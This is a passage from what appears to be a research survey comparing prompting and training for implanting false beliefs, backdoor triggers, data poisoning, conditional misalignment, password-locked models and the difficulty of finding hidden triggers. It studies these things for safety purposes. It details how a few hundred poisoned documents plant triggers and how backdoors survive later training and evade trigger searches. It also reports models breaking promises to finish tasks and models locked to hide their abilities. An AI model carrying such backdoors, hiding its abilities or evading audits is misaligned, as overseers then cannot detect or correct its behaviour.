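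Slocum and colleagues also trained truth probes on the model's internal vectors for statements of general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted claims. For all but the most egregious claims, the probes mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false, whether the claim came from a prompt or from documents. By contrast, Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting barely changed the probe scores for historical characters, perhaps because their prompts assigned a role, whereas those used by Slocum and colleagues argued for a fact.

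A stricter test gave different results. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, including implanted ones. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The table shows which false claims the probes failed to detect after document training.

| Kind of claim | Example | Claims the probes missed |
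|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
| Event before that date | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | None |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

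Most trained claims were therefore still distinguishable from ordinary knowledge. The model may still have believed them. The generated documents used words expressing surprise more often than normal text, and the probes may have detected traces of that wording rather than disbelief. The first row is also weak evidence that training persuaded the model, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events, and the original model often already found the false version more plausible.

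### Training documents labeled as false

Warnings also work differently in the prompt than in training documents. Slocum and colleagues added a line at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed exactly which parts were false. Neither warning had much effect on the final model's agreement with the false claims, except for egregious ones.

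When the researchers put a document labeled as false in the prompt and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily identified the contents as false. Yet training on the same document implanted the claim almost as well as training on it without the label. This is a case of negation neglect, in which a model learns a claim from training text but not the accompanying information that the claim is false. One possible reason is that the label is only a few tokens long, while treating the claim as true makes hundreds of other tokens in the document easier to predict.

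Telling the model to pretend did prevent it from learning the claim. The researchers trained it on conversations in which a system prompt identified the claim as false and told the model to play along. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer agreed with the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document than in a conversation. A model trained on debunked rumors might therefore repeat them, even if every page carries a correction.

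### Belief or obedience

Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not change a model's underlying beliefs. But a model that drops a prompted claim under challenge may just be following the newer instruction, an objection that also applies to Maiya and colleagues' prompted personas. If so, the result is weak evidence about what the model believed before the challenge.

The challenge about fine-tuning is especially open to this objection because the model is asked what it "actually" believes, "not what you were taught". That wording favors the trained claim almost by design, since that claim is in the weights and the prompted one is only in the text.

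The objection explains the debates less well, because nobody told the model to ignore its system prompt and the opponent offered arguments. But an assistant trained to be agreeable might give in to a persistent user regardless of what it believes. Resistance to argument isn't always a sign of belief either, since someone who believes a claim for good reasons should be willing to reconsider it. Slocum and colleagues report that trained models sometimes answered contradictions with vague remarks about the need for a "nuanced understanding".

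Their own additional tests show that the type of prompt matters. A model told to pretend that a claim was true agreed with it when asked ordinary questions, but not when asked to scrutinize its reasoning. It also dropped many of the claims when a false answer would have caused real harm, while the document-trained model kept them. This is good evidence that the trained model was not pretending. However, the harm test compared it with a model explicitly told to pretend, so it doesn't show that a model given a convincing prompt is pretending.

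System prompts were also the weakest of the ways tested to change a model's answers with text. The strongest was a web search tool that returned pages supporting the claim. For most kinds of false claim, the original model accepted the claim when the pages supported it about as often as trained models returned to the truth when the pages contradicted their training. A model may treat a system prompt as an instruction and a search result as evidence. If so, the main comparison was between the best form of training and a poor form of prompting.

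Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a prompt that seems to do more than assign a role. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini model "You are Qwen", the name of another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini admit its real identity. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, so Gemini wasn't simply obeying the system prompt. In more theatrical scenarios, telling the model that it could stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it do so. Smith and colleagues argue that a belief's stability probably depends more on its content than on whether it came from training or a prompt. Trained claims about gravity were weak, which supports this, but results for the same claims differed in Slocum and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the source matters as well.

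The word "belief" is part of the difficulty. Smith and colleagues say a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behavior. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. On either account, a model could accept a claim for some purposes and not for others, as the model trained on false physics did.

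Whether a prompt can reproduce the trained model's behavior is a narrower question, because it concerns only the model's answers. Slocum and colleagues did not choose their prompts to withstand challenges. A prompt that listed the opponent's likely arguments and replies to them might have made the original model defend the claim just as stubbornly. The original model would then match the trained model in those debates, even if it was only obeying the prompt, though it might still fail in situations the prompt's writer had not foreseen.

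### An experiment to tell them apart

An experiment to separate obedience from belief would need situations where the two lead to different behavior. Researchers could take a set of claims, some false and some true but unknown to the model, and present each one in four ways: as an instruction to pretend, in a convincing system prompt, in search results and in training documents. Three tests could then distinguish obedience from belief.

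| Test | A model that is only obeying | A model that has accepted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it that some of what it learned is false, without saying which part | Drops true and false claims about equally often | Drops mainly the claims that conflict with its other knowledge |
| Offer strong or weak counterevidence from sources with more or less authority | Responds mainly to the source's authority | Responds mainly to the strength of the evidence |
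| Give it a task that succeeds only if it acts on the truth, without mentioning the claim | Acts on its earlier knowledge | Acts on the claim |

In the last test, the model might control a real oven and be told that only the quality of the cake counts. The temperature it chose would be more informative than anything it said about baking.

It would also help to compare models given opposite claims, because any text about oven temperatures may make a model pay more attention to them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this for a similar reason. They trained two copies of a model on opposite claims, so that the difference in the copies' actions would show how much the claim itself affects behavior. One copy of a late training version of OpenAI's o3 learned that the program grading its work rewarded finishing the task, and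 the other learned that it rewarded honesty. The first copy broke a promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time, and the second did so 9% of the time. In an earlier version of o3, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Højmark and colleagues chose training because they expected the model to disbelieve such claims in a prompt or to recognize them as a test. The proposed experiment would check that assumption by using opposite claims in all four forms. If claims from search results passed the same tests as trained claims, the weakness of prompting in Slocum and colleagues' study would come from the kind of prompt they used. If only trained claims passed, even with the strongest evidence in the context, then models would treat what they read differently from what they learned in training, and better wording might not remove the difference.

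## Backdoors trained into the weights and trigger rules written in the prompt

The rule behind a backdoor is often short enough to state in one sentence, so it is easy to give a model the same rule through training or in a prompt. For example, a coding assistant that leaves out the password check in "Project Heron" files could have learned the rule in training, or it could be following a line in its system prompt. Its code would look the same either way.

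A backdoor is a conditional policy. It joins two ways of answering, and the input determines which one applies:

π(y | x) = π₁(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) if it does not

Here π₀ is the model's normal behavior and π₁ is the behavior tied to the trigger. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce π₁, and check that inputs without the trigger almost never produce it.

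*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces hidden rules of this kind in neural networks back to 2013 and notes that the trigger can be several short strings scattered across a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model, rather than a fixed phrase. A prompt could state a rule about scattered strings, but a model that reads "misbehave once someone has fine-tuned you" can't reliably tell from the text whether that has happened.

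### Trigger rules without training

The formula doesn't specify where the rule is stored, and experiments from early 2024 showed that it can be stored in a prompt. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) put trigger rules into the prompts of customized assistants. The triggers were single words, sentence structures or meanings, and the assistants remained useful on inputs without a trigger.

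Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, got a similar result without stating any rule. Their prompts contained worked examples, some with a trigger, and the models inferred the rule from these examples. On OPT models, an older open family, the average success rate was 95.0%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually changed by only a few percentage points. The tests were easy because the models only had to choose among a few labels for a short text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, reported success rates of up to 100% for written trigger rules on newer open and closed models.

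Developers now train models to follow conditional instructions because customers need them for harmless purposes, such as "if the user asks about refunds, give the phone number". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports training the model, in long conversations, to apply a conditional instruction only when its condition is met. A model that does this well will also be good at following a malicious trigger rule, unless it recognizes the rule as malicious and refuses.

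Context distillation can turn such a prompt into a trained backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a harmless example. A teacher model answered ordinary questions under a hidden system prompt that told it to steer every answer toward whales. The researchers then trained a student to give these answers when a trigger appeared and normal answers otherwise. A prompt had already made the teacher do everything the student does after the trigger, so training added only the link to the trigger, which a prompt could probably have stated too.

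A prompt can therefore produce the conditional behavior if a person can state the rule and the model will follow it. This argument does not cover models that refuse the rule or are too weak to understand it.

### Hidden from whom, and for how long

A trigger rule seems easier to hide in the weights than in the prompt, but this depends on how much access the person looking for it has. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) notes that platforms usually don't show custom instructions to end users, so a user may be unable to see either kind of rule. Someone who can read the system prompt will find a plainly written rule in minutes, but could have a complete copy of the weights and still not know which trigger to try.

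A written rule works only while it is in the context, whereas a trained backdoor needs only the trigger. Even when the rule stays in the context, the model may follow it less reliably over time, as happens with prompted personas. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow users' constraints in long simulated conversations. With a single constraint, accuracy fell as the conversation grew, by more than 11% in some cases, and with several constraints at once it fell by more than 40%. Because these constraints were ordinary instructions, the results may differ for trigger rules. Models might follow a trigger rule less reliably, because it can go unused for many turns, or more reliably, because the trigger itself is a reminder. An experiment could test this by placing the same trigger at different points in a long conversation, once with a trained backdoor and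 once with a written rule.

### How much data a backdoor takes

Training a rule into the weights takes much more text than writing it in the prompt, but less than researchers once assumed. They thought an attacker had to poison, or tamper with, a fixed percentage of the training data. Since larger models train on more text, attacking one would then require far more poisoned data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, and an increase of 50 was enough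 to make the text noticeably worse.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

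Success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in two other experiments. In one, they continued the training of a 6.9-billion-weight model so that a trigger would switch its language from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model also did not respond to strings that merely resembled the trigger, so it had learned a fairly precise condition.

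The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. A sentence of perhaps 20 tokens might produce the same behavior in a model that follows instructions. But the models trained from scratch were raw text predictors, and the smallest would probably not have understood such a sentence. Training can give a weak model a conditional behavior that a written rule could not, although worked examples in the prompt might.

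These results concern very simple behaviors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed.

### What remains after further training

In October 2026, two groups tracked backdoors through more realistic training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who adapts another party's model without knowing it has a backdoor. The developer fine-tunes the model on successful examples of software repair, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for solving such tasks itself. The table shows the attack success rate (%) of an ordinary backdoor on 100 inputs with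 the trigger. In the last column, the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the session instead of a random one.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning, early trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 30 | 100 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behavior, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. One percentage point is one input out of 100, so the small differences between the two stages mean little. Neither stage paired the trigger with a harmless response, so training apparently weakened the rule only as a side effect.

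A trained backdoor needs no instruction in the context, but the last column also shows that it still depends on the text around the trigger. In the 7-billion-weight model, the same trigger worked on 20 inputs when it appeared at a random point in the session and on only 2 when it appeared near the start.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, poisoning 0.1% of the training text to associate a trigger with a harmful command. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works in a computer's command line. After this second stage of training, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the harmful command on 92.7% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with another.

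In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. This is a reasonable way to measure risk because an attacker may get many chances, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. Zhan and colleagues made only one attempt per input.

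The first trigger's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had been low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. Clean training therefore made this backdoor usable instead of removing it. On inputs without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on ordinary tests were close to those of unpoisoned models. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the training text), the harder trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts.

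The backdoors were also stronger in larger models. With the more effective trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend for poisoning without triggers, using planted comments that made models favor one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of this effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The experiments differ in many ways, so these opposite effects of model size may not hold in general. But any later change in how a model answers can affect a preference that shows in ordinary answers, while a backdoor is less exposed because clean data hardly ever contains its rare trigger.

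Further training can change how the model responds to a rule written in the prompt, though it doesn't change the rule's text. Better training in following instructions would make the rule more effective, while safety training might lead the model to refuse to follow it.

### A backdoor nobody planted

A model can also acquire something like a backdoor by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment. All three made the models look safe on the usual test questions, but the misbehavior came back when the prompt resembled the harmful training data.

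The simplest remedy is to dilute the harmful data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then tested them on eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each question 100 times without a system prompt and 100 times with one instructing the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions and the system prompt contained no request for anything harmful. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

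| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding-style prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

A developer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that even the mixture with 90% insecure code was nearly harmless. But after training on data that was 80% benign, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time when given the coding-style prompt. The original GPT-4o gave none, so the behavior came from the trained weights and the prompt only triggered it.

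The cue can also be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on recipes in which only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. When fish recipes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip", and 4.3% were misaligned when they asked about making a quick buck "in the maritime industry".

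Dubiński and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two things a model can learn from harmful examples. It can learn to behave badly everywhere, or only in contexts like those of the examples. Either change makes the harmful training answers more probable. Benign examples discourage the first because they show good behavior in ordinary chat, but they don't discourage the second if they never include code or fish. Adding them as a remedy therefore teaches the model, by contrast with the harmful examples, when to behave normally.

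The result works like a backdoor, in that the model behaves harmfully after a cue and normally otherwise. But nobody chose the cue or the harmful answers, and the developer may not know that either exists. The harmful behavior is also broader than the training data. The model was trained on insecure code, but under the coding-style prompt it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

A prompt could try to copy this pattern by telling the original model to answer maliciously whenever the user asks for a Python string. Even if the model obeyed, its behavior would probably match only roughly. On some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share grew, and a one-sentence rule would not predict which questions these are.

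The second remedy, fine-tuning on benign chat after the harmful data, worked better. After 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding-style prompt. This was about ten times the rate without the prompt, but far below the 22.3% for the mixture. Most of these misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

### Prompts that become triggers

The third remedy is inoculation prompting. The developer adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during the harmful training and removes it afterward. The prompt is meant to account for the bad behavior, so that training changes the model's default behavior less.

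Inoculation prompting ties the behavior to the prompt and can turn the prompt into a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with benign examples. When asked its name in the answer format used for that set, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did so at most 1% of the time without a system prompt. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100%.

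Other prompts also brought the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that follows a written rule responds to its meaning, so telling it never to adopt a character should not make it adopt one. The trained condition seems to depend partly on the words the prompts share, regardless of what they mean in the sentence. But under the "be funny" prompt, some models never showed the persona and others showed it 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, only wordings very close to the original worked.

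Two changes to the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a milder experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under its inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's text and 11.6% after training on its own. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate to 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. The reasoning may help by giving a harmless explanation for each wrong answer.

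### An attempt to break the link

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, October 2026) described conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. If every training prompt that mentions computer security has a bad answer, the data don't determine whether the bad answers depend on the request or only on the setting. The obvious correction is to add examples with the same setting but good answers.

Building these examples doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the data. Their method takes the opening sentences of random training prompts, in which users describe their situation before asking for anything, and attaches them to ordinary safety examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. For example, a user might mention looking after a company's network, then ask for a dinner recipe and get a normal one.

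Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice. They asked it general questions with and without a preceding sentence about the user's situation in that field. Each defense in the table adds safety examples equal in number to 20% of the harmful set. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Security, no cue | Security, cue | Legal, no cue | Legal, cue | Medical, no cue | Medical, cue |
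|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 36.0 | 63.4 | 37.7 | 69.5 | 34.4 | 75.3 |
| With ordinary safety examples | 1.9 | 18.9 | 2.9 | 41.9 | 5.6 | 58.2 |
| With ContextLift | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Ordinary safety examples nearly eliminated misalignment when there was no cue, but much of it remained when a cue was present. ContextLift removed most of what remained. Repeating the safety examples without ContextLift's added sentences gave no improvement, which supports the explanation. Sentences from everyday chats gave about three quarters of the benefit, so the model apparently needed mainly to learn that a description of someone's situation is no reason to misbehave.

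The method does not make the model safe in the field it was trained on. When users asked directly for security, legal or medical advice, at least 92.9% of the answers were still misaligned, about the same as with ordinary safety examples. Mai and Kaczér wanted to preserve the trained behavior in that field, since a company that fine-tunes models for customers can't know which tasks are harmful. They tested only one model, and the method covers only cues that appear in the training prompts, so it may not help against a cue such as an answer format.

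### How a trigger takes effect inside the model

Research on internal mechanisms helps explain what training adds when it creates a backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had deliberately included harmless backdoors. One fixed phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

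Earlier studies of these models traced how the French trigger works in the version with eight billion weights. Attention in the early layers gathers information about the trigger's words at its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary probes for language do not detect, and the feedforward network in the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. The backdoor uses parts of the model that already handle language rather than a separate module.

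Antoun and colleagues looked for the individual steps with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Here b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is how active the feature is. Most hⱼ are zero for any one token. A feature detects the trigger if it is active on triggered prompts and inactive on others, including ordinary requests for translation. To test whether features also control the behavior, the researchers set their activations to zero on triggered prompts, or added a feature's direction on prompts with no trigger.

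Many features, especially those in the attention and feedforward steps, detected the trigger almost perfectly but had little influence on the output. The features that controlled the output language were in the running vectors that pass from layer to layer. Adding one such direction in the middle of the model caused it to continue up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French. In one setting, switching off a group of features reduced the rate of French continuations after the trigger by 79 percentage points.

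Features detected the German trigger much better than they controlled the output language. When the autoencoders had trained on the models' usual mix of text, the best detectors for the two triggers both scored 0.946 out of 1. Yet the best German feature in that setting made only 7% of ordinary prompts continue in German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German makes up less than 1% of the models' training data.

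If this account is right, the backdoor training mostly connected a new trigger to an existing ability. This fits the view that training doesn't extend what prompts can make a model do, since a request for French can activate the same ability. It also fits the earlier finding that adding one constant vector can reproduce a backdoor, provided that the vector makes the model attend to the trigger. However, switching languages is a simple behavior that the models could already perform, and a backdoor with a more unusual output might need new mechanisms.

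### When training does not confine the behavior

Fine-tuning does not always tie a behavior cleanly to its trigger. In their work on the persona hierarchy model, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the same system prompt, which served as the trigger. They asked the model general questions under that prompt and five others. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers under each prompt.

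| System prompt during training | Same prompt in the test | Other prompts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A random code | 60.7 | 49.3 |
| A session number | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| A date in the future | 60.8 | 40.3 |
| An unusual persona | 67.0 | 27.7 |

When the trigger was a random code or number, the model misbehaved almost as often without it as with it. Plain fine-tuning had changed the model's default behavior and created hardly any backdoor. This is probably partly because every training conversation contained the trigger, so the data gave the model no evidence that the trigger mattered. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, the benign chats unintentionally supplied that evidence.

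The persona confined the behavior better than the code, although its training data had the same gap. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how much each system prompt changes the model's internal state. A meaningless code leaves the model close to its default persona, so training under the code changes the default. A strange persona moves the model further away, so more of the training applies to that persona alone. Across 120 fine-tuned models with other trained behaviors, they measured how far the average activations under each training prompt were from those under no system prompt. This distance correlated with how narrowly the behavior was confined to its prompt, at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

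Good behavior can also generalize too far. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models only on answers appropriate in their original setting, then tested them in settings where the same behavior was wrong. Depending on the model, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% for gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% for privacy.

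A prompt writer can limit a rule with the word "only". Training data has to convey the same limit through examples, and the model may learn a different condition from the one the developer intended.

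## Behaviors that some prompt reaches but nobody may find

Someone who trains a backdoor into a model knows a prompt that produces the hidden behavior, but an auditor who receives only the model may never find that prompt.

### Models locked with a password

Such a prompt exists by design in the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built in 2024. They trained each model on two kinds of examples:

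x → answer from a weak model

password + x + password → answer from a strong model

Training raised the probability of each answer given the text before it. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the researchers added a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would respond to the correct password rather than to any added sentence.

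One locked model had seven billion weights and could program well, but without the password it wrote code like a one-billion-weight model. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets the model to exhibit it. The locked model possesses the stronger programming ability because the password, a short sentence containing no information about programming, brings it out.

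The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as coding or math, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have made an existing ability available without the password. It also tended to unlock abilities in subjects that the demonstrations didn't cover, even when each subject had its own password.

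Fine-tuning did not always work so well. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the level reached with the password, no matter how many demonstrations were used. Small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked later. Where good demonstrations were unavailable, the researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the ability in coding, but worked less well in math when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

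These experiments don't measure how hard it would be to find a working prompt, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaks. A naturally hidden ability may also depend on context in a more complicated way than one locked behind a password.

### When a prompt supplies the ability itself

Much depends on which prompts count as reasonable, since Greenblatt and colleagues exclude those that supply the ability, such as the French-English dictionary.

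Suppose a model knows no French. One team fine-tunes it on a list of 5,000 French words and their translations, while another puts the same list in the prompt. Both versions now translate the words correctly. If the list counts as an acceptable prompt, prompting has matched training; otherwise, training has given the model an ability that no acceptable prompt could have brought out.

The exclusion makes sense for Greenblatt and colleagues, who want to find dangerous abilities that a user could exploit through prompts or that a misaligned model could use. A user who has to supply all the answers gains little from the model. But in a comparison of prompting with training, the same standard should apply to the training data, which also contains a dictionary in the form of 5,000 word pairs. By contrast, the single demonstration that unlocks a coding model supplies almost as little information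 as the password does.

Many prompts, such as a few grammar rules or twenty worked examples, fall between a password and a dictionary. One way to judge them is to test the model on items the prompt leaves out. If a list of 100 French words also improves the translation of other French words, the prompt has probably brought out knowledge the model already had. If only the listed words improve, the prompt supplied the answers. Some prompts, such as the statement that City 50337 is Paris, do both.

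Even with a clear rule about which prompts count, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an untested prompt might still reveal it.

### Why searching for a prompt can be hard

Missing information is not the only source of this difficulty. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any hard prompt of polynomial length makes the right answers probable enough, even when the searcher knows those answers and all the model's weights.

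The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Yu and colleagues proved this by showing how to turn any case of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a search for a prompt.

A 3-SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables or their negations and is satisfied if at least one of the three holds. The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. For example:

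- Clause 1: A or B or not C
- Clause 2: not A or not B or C

Yu and colleagues build a transformer whose vocabulary has a token for each variable and each clause. Its attention layer averages over the text, which measures how often each token occurs. A variable counts as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the text, and as false if it is absent or very rare. The query is the token for clause 1, and the correct answer lists the remaining clauses in order and then stops. The weights give each next token in this answer a high score only if the clause before it is satisfied.

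The table shows how this works in the small example, leaving out the exact thresholds.

| Prompt | True variables | What the model does after the query "1" |
|---|---|---|
| C C C | C | Fails to produce "2", because clause 1 is false |
| A A A B B B | A and B | Produces "2" but fails to stop, because clause 2 is false |
| A A A C C C | A and C | Produces "2" and stops, which is the right answer |

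A successful prompt therefore encodes a solution to the 3-SAT problem. Conversely, anyone who has a solution can write a successful prompt by repeating the tokens of the true variables often enough. (The proof handles solutions in which all variables have the same value separately, since these are easy to check.)

### What NP-completeness does and does not rule out

No method can solve every case of this problem in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they are equal, a polynomial-time method exists, though it might still be too slow to use.

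The theorem is also about worst cases. Yu and colleagues designed their transformer around a logic puzzle, and it has little in common with a model trained on ordinary text. Finding a prompt that makes a modern assistant answer in German, for example, takes a few seconds. Yu and colleagues also note that their result about finding the best prompt doesn't apply to the usual search methods, which stop at a prompt that no small change improves. A developer often needs only a good prompt, and the theorem doesn't show that good prompts are rare or hard to find in typical models.

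Until October 2026, the theorem seemed to support a stronger conclusion. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. If that were true, the worst-case time for finding a prompt would have to grow at least exponentially with some power of the problem's size, because Yu and colleagues' construction makes the problem only polynomially larger.

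OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, with a proof formalized in the Lean language. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n. If it grew like √n, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. NP-completeness is therefore no longer a reason to expect that finding a prompt takes exponential time.

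This hasn't made prompts easier to find in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility when the input has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't necessarily give an equally fast way to find prompts, because translating a prompt problem into 3-SAT can make it much larger.

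### Searching for a trigger

Practical searches already fail on very short triggers. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Gemma models to answer science questions wrongly when a trigger appeared. Three models had the passwords "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. Another gave wrong answers when a system log indicated that someone was auditing it.

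The researchers told the search methods which behavior to look for but not what triggered it. One method, GCG, uses the model's gradients to estimate which single-token change would most increase the probability of a wrong answer, makes that change, and repeats. Another, EPO, does the same but also favors natural-sounding text. The table shows how often each recovered the trigger, in percent.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
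|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Two-token password | 0 | 0 |
| Three-token password | 0 | 0 |
| Signs of an audit | 0 | 0 |

Graham and colleagues attribute the failures on longer passwords to the lack of partial credit. If "blooming" alone has no effect, the search gets no sign that it has found half of the password. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, trying every three-token password would take about 16 quadrillion attempts.

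The search worked much better when the researchers trained a probe to recognize the audit trigger from the model's activations, then used EPO to find text that activated the probe. This text made the model give the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Suitable prompts were therefore not especially rare, and the original search had failed because it lacked a useful signal. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

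In models with password-protected harmful behavior, EPO sometimes produced the target behavior without finding the password, for example by changing the task or finding an unexpected trigger. An unexpected trigger shows that a prompt without the password can produce the behavior, but it doesn't reveal the rule that the attacker trained.

Triggers in deployed systems can be harder to guess than a password. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) points out that a trigger may depend on the tools available to a model. Testing the model in a simple chat window could then miss the trigger.

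### Fragments that also work as triggers

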